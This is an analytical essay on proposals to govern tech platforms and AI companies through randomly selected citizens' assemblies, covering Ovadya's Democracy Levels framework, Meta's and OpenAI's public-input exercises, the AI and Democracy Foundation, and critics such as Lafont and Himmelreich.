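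Participants in the industry-wide forum, which also involved Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, accepted AI agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they were wary of using agents for risky medical or financial tasks, but more open to independent agents if users had safeguards such as final approval.

In its overview of the forums, Meta promises only that the results will "inform" its products and policies, which is weaker than either promise in Ovadya's example. It says the metaverse forum had a direct role in one product change, which gave people who build public virtual worlds the option to use "mute assist", a speech-detection tool.

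### The case for a lottery

Ovadya starts from the conflicts of interest in platform policy, where executives have a financial stake and politicians have an electoral one. In the United States, the Constitution also limits what the government can do about speech. The usual reply is that elected governments already regulate platforms, as the European Union does with its Digital Services Act, and that voters can remove those governments. Ovadya agrees that governments have a crucial role and would let them argue their case before an assembly or convene one themselves.

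Aytac, a political theorist at Utrecht University, is less trusting of politicians. *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* compares politicians who control ranking algorithms to a defendant who picks the jury. The comparison works well for feeds and political ads, which can affect whether a politician stays in office. It is less convincing for privacy, where most legislators have no such stake.

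There is decent evidence that ordinary people can handle difficult questions. Ovadya relies on a 2019 article in *Science* by John Dryzek and colleagues, who cite research finding that well-structured deliberation promoted understanding in divided societies such as Bosnia and Northern Ireland. They also report that like-minded partisans do not polarize further in such deliberation.

But a group's judgment depends on its briefing, and BIT acknowledged that it had not told the climate assemblies how well each option was likely to work. Some participants also struggled to tell false claims from misleading ones, although the assemblies were only supposed to discuss misleading ones. The votes are good evidence that participants valued open discussion, but poor evidence that labels are the best remedy.

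The sponsor can also shape the result by choosing the question. In the AI glasses forum, participants considered three proposals about recording, all of which assumed that people would wear the glasses. Ovadya's proposal would help, because it calls for a neutral organizer and lets members develop their own proposals and call more witnesses. But in his Facebook example the company still chooses the topic, so it could hold an assembly on political ads but never one on the ranking formula that earns its money.

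### Speaking for people who weren't there

Ovadya claims that an assembly's decision carries a "people's mandate", partly because most people could identify with a member whose life resembles theirs. Paolo Spada and Tiago Peixoto doubt that assemblies are representative enough for such claims. In DemocracySpot's *New publication*, they point out that most assemblies have about 70 members or fewer, while the political scientist Robert Dahl, an early advocate of the idea, suggested 1,000.

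The 70% threshold in Ovadya's example solves part of this problem. If 70 members of a truly random group of 100 back a proposal, the margin of error is about nine points, so between 61% and 79% of the population would probably back it after the same preparation. A vote of 51 to 49 would be very weak evidence of what the majority of the population would support.

Larger numbers don't correct for who agrees to take part, however. Ovadya's organizer draws only from users who have signed up. Balancing the sample by age and education won't make its members typical in their interest in politics or their willingness to give up several weekends. Spada and Peixoto would base the legitimacy of assemblies on including people whom politics usually leaves out and on preventing organized minorities from dominating, rather than on representativeness. They also suggest combining several assemblies to fill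 the gaps.

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving assemblies the power to make policy, even if their members are a perfect sample of the public. The public can't vote the members out, so everyone else has to defer to a body they did not choose. Deliberation makes this harder to accept, because the members may come to hold views that the rest of the population doesn't share. Ovadya suggests broadcasting the hearings, but that helps only the people who watch them.

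Aytac replies that the boards he proposes would take power from corporations that are already unaccountable, not from elected legislatures. This is a good but partial answer. Facebook's users did not choose Zuckerberg either, and a random group of them has a better claim to speak for the rest. But a board can be more legitimate than a chief executive and still lack a popular mandate. In Ireland, one of Ovadya's main examples, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, but the mandate to remove it came from the whole electorate in a 2018 referendum.

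### Keeping the promise

Ovadya thinks companies have reasons to give up some control. Chief executives often don't want the blame for decisions that will anger somebody, and a public mandate could protect them from partisan pressure. Assemblies should also be cheaper than the Oversight Board, to which Facebook committed $130 million. These are better reasons to hold an assembly than to obey one whose decision would be expensive. In Ovadya's example, only the embarrassment of breaking his word would force Zuckerberg to keep it.

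France shows how weak that pressure can be. Ovadya cites as a success the country's climate convention, in which 150 randomly selected citizens drew up 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised the whole country that the proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or into regulation. He rejected three almost immediately, and the climate law that followed in August 2021, two months before Ovadya's paper appeared, weakened or omitted many of the others. A company could probably retreat from a similar promise to its users.

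Paris did better with a permanent assembly. Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues report in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* that in July 2024 the city council adopted a homelessness bill that the assembly had drafted. The city's governance rules had given the assembly a formal role since 2021. Its members worked with politicians and officials to turn 43 ideas into 20 measures. Elected councillors still cast the deciding vote, but they had less reason to reject a bill they had helped to write.

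### Councils and boards with formal powers

Paul Gowder, a law professor at Northwestern University, would also replace one-off events with permanent institutions, and describes his plan as a kind of constitution for assemblies like Ovadya's. It has three layers of councils. Local councils of up to about 50 people, chosen by lottery, would hear appeals over deleted posts and propose changes to suit local conditions. Companies would have to respond publicly to each proposal and give their reasons. Local councils would choose most of the members of regional councils, which would choose a global council.

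Companies would still write most of their own rules, but 80% of the regional councils acting together could block a change. Gowder accepts that ordinary people can also do harm, for example if Hindu nationalists sat on an Indian council, but he expects the layers to check one another. He estimates a staff of a few thousand people, which would cost little compared with the $13 billion Facebook reportedly spent on content moderation over five years.

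Aytac would put a board of 51 randomly selected citizens inside each of the largest platform companies. Members would serve three-year terms, with a third of the seats changing every year. A board could freeze an algorithm, veto a new one or commission a replacement from outside engineers, and the company would have to cooperate. Courts could check whether a decision concerned democratic communication and whether it violated free speech or discriminated against anyone, but they could not overrule a board just because they thought its choice was unwise.

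These powers answer the complaint that companies can ignore an assembly, but they make the members' dependence on experts a more serious problem. Aytac would have rival experts challenge one another in front of the board, and campaign groups that collected enough signatures could take part in the hearings that set its agenda. Each of the country's ten biggest parties would appoint one adviser to help train the members. This arrangement suits the Netherlands better than the United States, where most of the ten parties would have no seats in Congress.

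Gowder's councils could begin as a voluntary agreement among companies, though he would prefer an international treaty. Aytac's boards would require changes to corporate law, so the politicians he doesn't trust with algorithms would have to create boards that neither they nor the companies could control.

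## Democratic decisions about AI: the Democracy Levels and the AI and Democracy Foundation

Ovadya extended platform democracy to AI companies in *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, an October 2023 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*. He feared that a few corporations or authoritarian states would control extraordinarily powerful AI systems, or that everyone would have unrestricted access to such systems and some people would use them to cause irreversible harm.

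A developer faces both dangers when it decides whether to release a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and retrain the model. Open release reduces corporate control and makes research easier, but people have already retrained some powerful open models to remove their safeguards, and a developer can't recall the copies. One company's choice could therefore affect the whole planet permanently. Ovadya notes that some people want a global ban on releasing certain systems, but he doesn't endorse one. He warns that global agreements should cover only issues that significantly affect everyone.

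Developers can't undo the release of a model's weights, but they can still publish weights they have held back. This is a good reason to require a decision before release, though it doesn't settle who should decide, since a regulator could also review releases. Ovadya argues for an assembly because rival companies and governments have no body they all trust to weigh their competing values. He suggests that a company such as OpenAI or Google could convene one every quarter to update the principles its models follow, and that the United Nations could convene one on biosecurity. AI tools would translate, summarize and look for common ground. A global assembly would supplement negotiations between governments, which would still have to enforce any ban.

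### Available, consulted or democratic

Companies often say they are democratizing AI when they make it cheap or publish it openly. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger, Ovadya and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the term: widening AI's use, its development, its profits, and control over its governance. These goals can conflict. A developer that publishes a model's weights lets more people use and develop it, but makes that decision alone for everyone who bears the risk. A fair public vote to withhold the weights would make governance more democratic but the model less available.

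Consultation is also different, because a company can ask thousands of people for their opinions and still make the whole decision itself. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, call a process democratic if its participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage of the decision. Their Democracy Levels grade how much power a company or regulator has given to such processes. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

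| Level | Role of the democratic process | Example: rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | An assembly makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | An assembly writes rules that take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them under a procedure or criteria set in advance |
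| L3 | Binds the company | The company must adopt the rules unless an agreed procedure finds them infeasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever a set condition arises, such as the planned deployment of a new model |
| L5 | Governs the system itself | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when and how such processes happen |

A decision moves up a level when the company gives up another form of control. At L2 it can no longer interpret the result freely, at L3 it loses its veto, and at L4 it can no longer avoid difficult questions by not asking them. Companies can take these steps cautiously, for example by making a decision binding for only two years.

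Each level applies to one area of decision-making, so a company could be at L2 on releasing models and at L4 on how its models behave. A high level means little if the area is trivial, so an L4 process for choosing a chatbot's name would transfer less power than an L2 process for deciding whether to release model weights.

Ovadya and colleagues suggest three tests for whether a decision deserves a democratic process: it affects third parties, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify running one. Releasing the weights of a dangerous model passes all three. A chatbot's tone usually fails the second, because users can change it or switch to another product.

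### Judging the process

More power is not always better. If an assembly is badly informed, a binding vote commits the company to a bad decision. The framework therefore judges quality separately, on thirteen dimensions in three groups:

- **Process quality** covers whether participants represent the affected population, have the information they need and reason together, and whether they reach a usable decision. It also covers resistance to manipulation and whether outsiders can understand and verify what happened.
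- **Delegation** covers whether the company has built the process into its operations, committed itself to the result and found a technical or legal way to bind itself.
- **Trust** covers whether the public knows about the process, will take part and accepts the result, and whether watchdogs can hold the company to its promises.

Evaluators record their answers on a "system card" and judge the highest level at which they would trust the process. The paper includes a partial card for the Habermas Machine, an AI tool that drafts statements a group might endorse, predicts how each member would rank them and revises the winning statement after members criticize it. The card describes the tool as well suited to finding common ground, but lists three weaknesses: it doesn't inform participants, people could misstate their views to skew the result, and its statements are not ready to implement. The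 last weakness alone would keep it at L1, because L2 requires a decision that a company can put directly into effect.

The power of a decision process can be unrelated to its quality. Ovadya and colleagues put the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts at L4 because they regularly bind Meta, although the board was not designed to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI aim to be representative but reach only L1. Two of the paper's authors worked at Meta, but this low rating does not favour the company.

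Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI also reaches L1. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a chatbot. Anthropic edited the results and used them to train a research model, and later used one clause in training a model it released. The exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set rules in advance for editing and rejecting the public's principles.

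### OpenAI's public input, placed on the levels

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Artificial Intelligence* directory. Ovadya advised the programme. The ten teams listed in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* built and tested prototypes, including one for "collective dialogues" and another called Generative Social Choice. The grants paid for research into these processes but gave none of them authority over a model.

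OpenAI came closer to a real decision with the exercise it describes in *Collective alignment* (2025), which sought public views on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and OpenAI looked for disagreements between the two sets of rankings. Researchers and an automated system turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest "based on principle or feasibility".

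This belongs at L1 because OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote the proposals and made the decisions. To reach L2, participants would have had to agree on Model Spec wording that would take effect by default, and OpenAI would have needed a veto procedure fixed beforehand. At L3, OpenAI could have rejected their wording as infeasible, but not on principle.

Even L1 is a generous rating if the process has to be representative. About a third of participants lived in the United States, and everyone had to read English. Participants also did not deliberate. OpenAI acknowledges that they judged answers in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that it never asked them whether the final proposals matched what they meant. By the distinction the AI and Democracy Foundation draws in its *Frequently asked questions*, OpenAI's exercise was closer to market research, in which people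 give their existing opinions without balanced information or time to reason through trade-offs, than to deliberation.

OpenAI reports that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This is weak evidence that the public endorses the Model Spec, because participants reacted to sample answers and did not review the document, and OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the ranking model. The disagreements, which are more informative, clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. An assembly could have heard the arguments for restriction on these topics before deciding.

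OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the data. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same study to build a dataset of 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria for judging answers. The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the model should avoid religious commentary under one criterion and include the Islamic context under another. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

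Scores based on the criteria predicted which answer an individual preferred a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of comparisons. The dataset could help outsiders check how far a model departs from what these participants wanted. But it doesn't move OpenAI above L1, because the company has no obligation to act on the scores.

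### The foundation and its projects

The AI and Democracy Foundation describes its mission as making trustworthy democratic processes "available and empowered when needed". It is a California nonprofit legally named Thoughtful Tech Project Inc. Ovadya is chief executive and one of four board members, and the team page lists eleven people, including Thorburn and several others who co-wrote the Democracy Levels. The foundation doesn't name its funders on that page.

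In its strategy work, the foundation identifies what democratic institutions lack and advises funders and researchers on what to build. It also supports the people and tools needed to run assemblies, and tries to persuade companies and governments to use them. It does not mainly run assemblies itself, though it says it has supported Meta and OpenAI in piloting deliberative processes. Ovadya's organization needs these companies' cooperation while also grading them with its framework, which is a reason to want other evaluators too.

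The best-documented project is a set of grants for deliberation software. In 2024 Ovadya distributed $200,000 from the Mina Foundation through Metagov, which researches digital governance. Metagov's *Project Update* on the work in 2026 reports that 21 teams received grants, and that the effort now involves more than 30 teams and individuals. The aim is to let an organizer combine tools from different makers, for example by collecting opinions in one and summarizing them in another. That October the teams demonstrated progress towards exporting data in a defined format.

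A working group has since drafted a shared vocabulary for such data, and two organizations, StartinBlox and Open Source Politics, have built it into their Democracy Data Space. Other work has moved more slowly. The group designing instructions for AI facilitators paused while it looked for funding, and a study with Oxford on how ideas spread between discussion groups had an experimental design and a budget but no results. This work is useful infrastructure, but none of it is evidence that an AI company has made a better or more democratic decision.

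Case Law for AI began as Case Law for AI Policy, one of OpenAI's ten grant projects. A general rule such as "respect the user's autonomy" does not settle hard cases. The project explores whether people could judge particular cases instead, so that a model could follow their judgments as a court follows precedents. This would suit an assembly, whose members may find it easier to agree on a case than on a principle. Someone would still have to decide which precedent fits a new situation. The foundation's *Adoption* page lists the project as still exploratory and names no company using it.

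The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also funds Ovadya. Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme aims to check AI systems against mathematical specifications of what is safe. An engineer can try to prove that a system keeps the risk of an accident below some limit, but people still have to decide what limit to accept. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.4 call for proposals* (2024) therefore sought ways for diverse groups to deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk. Ovadya leads one of the six teams ARIA chose, with a project titled "Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure".

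The foundation describes two strands of work under the programme, one on using deliberation to define safety specifications and another on building democratic accountability into AI companies. It has announced no results from either on its project pages. The hardest step may be translating an assembly's decisions into mathematics. If an assembly decides that a risk is acceptable "only in emergencies", specialists have to formalise that phrase, and they could repeat OpenAI's mistake of not checking the final wording with the participants.

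In September 2025, the foundation also launched the Deliberation and Technology Network with DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, to help connect people in the field (*DelibTech Network*). The foundation's Democratic Capabilities Gap Map lists research questions and missing tools for each dimension of a good process.

### Is participation the right remedy?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects much of this agenda in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He argues that wider participation in AI governance meets no real demand for legitimacy and duplicates existing institutions. In his view, it also uses resources in ways that create injustice, can miss moral problems that the public doesn't notice, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

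Pay and childcare reduce the burden on participants. The Democracy Levels can also grade regulators, which brings Ovadya's position closer to Himmelreich's than the title suggests. Ovadya and colleagues add that companies have better information than governments and can act faster, that AI crosses borders, and that politicians may want to entrench their own power. The charge of duplication is strong where a competent regulator already sets safety standards, but weaker for a chatbot's default behaviour, much of which companies decide without any legislature considering it.

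Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han (2025) doubt that lotteries and deliberation are the right focus. In *AI and Democratic Publics*, they cite Ovadya's work among research that rests on strong, often unstated assumptions about how democracy works. They would instead study lasting publics and how these shape collective behaviour. The difference matters because a union or campaign group can keep pressing a company that ignores an assembly's vote after the assembly has disbanded. Ovadya and colleagues include watchdogs in their trust dimensions, but their framework can only record that such groups are missing.

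The same weakness limits their answer to the complaint that public consultation is mostly public relations. They hope the levels will expose companies that claim to be more democratic than they are, and the L1 ratings show how that could work. But L1 is a flattering label, because a company can reach a "democracy level" without giving up any power. The levels will deter exaggeration only if journalists, regulators or customers treat L1 as consultation only.

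### Speed and the missing electorate

Supporters concede that deliberation is slow. DemocracyNext says that more than 1,000 assemblies and similar processes have taken place worldwide, but that they are resource-intensive and hard to scale. The Democracy Levels paper describes a hypothetical British assembly on AI persuasion that would need 60 hours of meetings, plus time to recruit members and prepare evidence.

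Ovadya suggests convening assemblies on a regular schedule and choosing the question shortly beforehand. An assembly could also set conditions in advance, such as the tests a model must pass before release, and leave staff to apply them. That works for predictable decisions, and the framework treats emergencies as a reason to choose a lower level. Skipping deliberation doesn't guarantee speed either. OpenAI based its survey on the February 2025 version of the Model Spec and didn't announce its changes until late August.

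AI could shorten the work, but it would also influence the outcome. At a July 2026 workshop in Seoul, participants discussed a project in which an AI moderator interviewed 81,000 people. Some warned that the moderator had real power because it chose what to ask and how to convey the answers (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Supercooperation*, 2026). The problem is worse if an AI company's own model summarizes what the public thinks of that company. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern such deliberation.

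A worldwide decision raises the question of who belongs in the lottery. If every person had an equal chance, India and China would supply about a third of the members. A lottery among a product's users would favour richer countries and exclude people who are affected by the product but don't use it. Someone has to choose between these populations before there is an assembly to approve the choice. Ovadya wants investment in running lotteries where they are now difficult, and argues in *Democracy as Approximation* (2024) that every real democracy falls short of its ideal. A global assembly could be more representative than a company's board. That makes it a reasonable source of advice, but a binding decision would need agreement on who belongs in the lottery.

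Authoritarian states make this harder. Ovadya thinks China might accept a global assembly if it controlled how the proceedings reached its public. But he argues that assemblies gain legitimacy when the public can follow the members as they learn and change their minds. Chinese censorship would remove that source of legitimacy for more than a billion people.

### Why a company would give up power

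Ovadya and colleagues argue that sharing decisions can hurt a company less than new regulation, antitrust action or a loss of public trust. A democratic process can also settle disputes that leave managers unable to act, and it may show rival developers that a company's intentions are benign. Ovadya and colleagues don't estimate how large these benefits are. A company racing its competitors would also have to believe that a binding process wouldn't give an advantage to a rival without one.

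Voluntary arrangements are fragile. Ovadya worked with Twitter on a pilot assembly, but it stalled when the company changed hands in 2022. The foundation now hopes to help AI companies make irrevocable commitments that require public participation before high-stakes decisions. A new owner or chief executive could not cancel such commitments, and they would amount to L4 if the results of the participation were binding. In *Who do you work with and how do you work with them?*, its 2026 account of this work, the foundation describes them as a goal to achieve "over time".

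Many people who build such tools are pessimistic about incentives. At the end of the Seoul workshop, 57 participants voted on 33 statements. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, they agreed most with the statement that real political incentives would defeat most of today's AI tools for cooperation. Meta accepted binding rulings from its Oversight Board, but each concerns a particular post. A binding vote on whether to release a new model could cost a company far more, and neither Anthropic's experiment nor OpenAI's gave the public such a vote.
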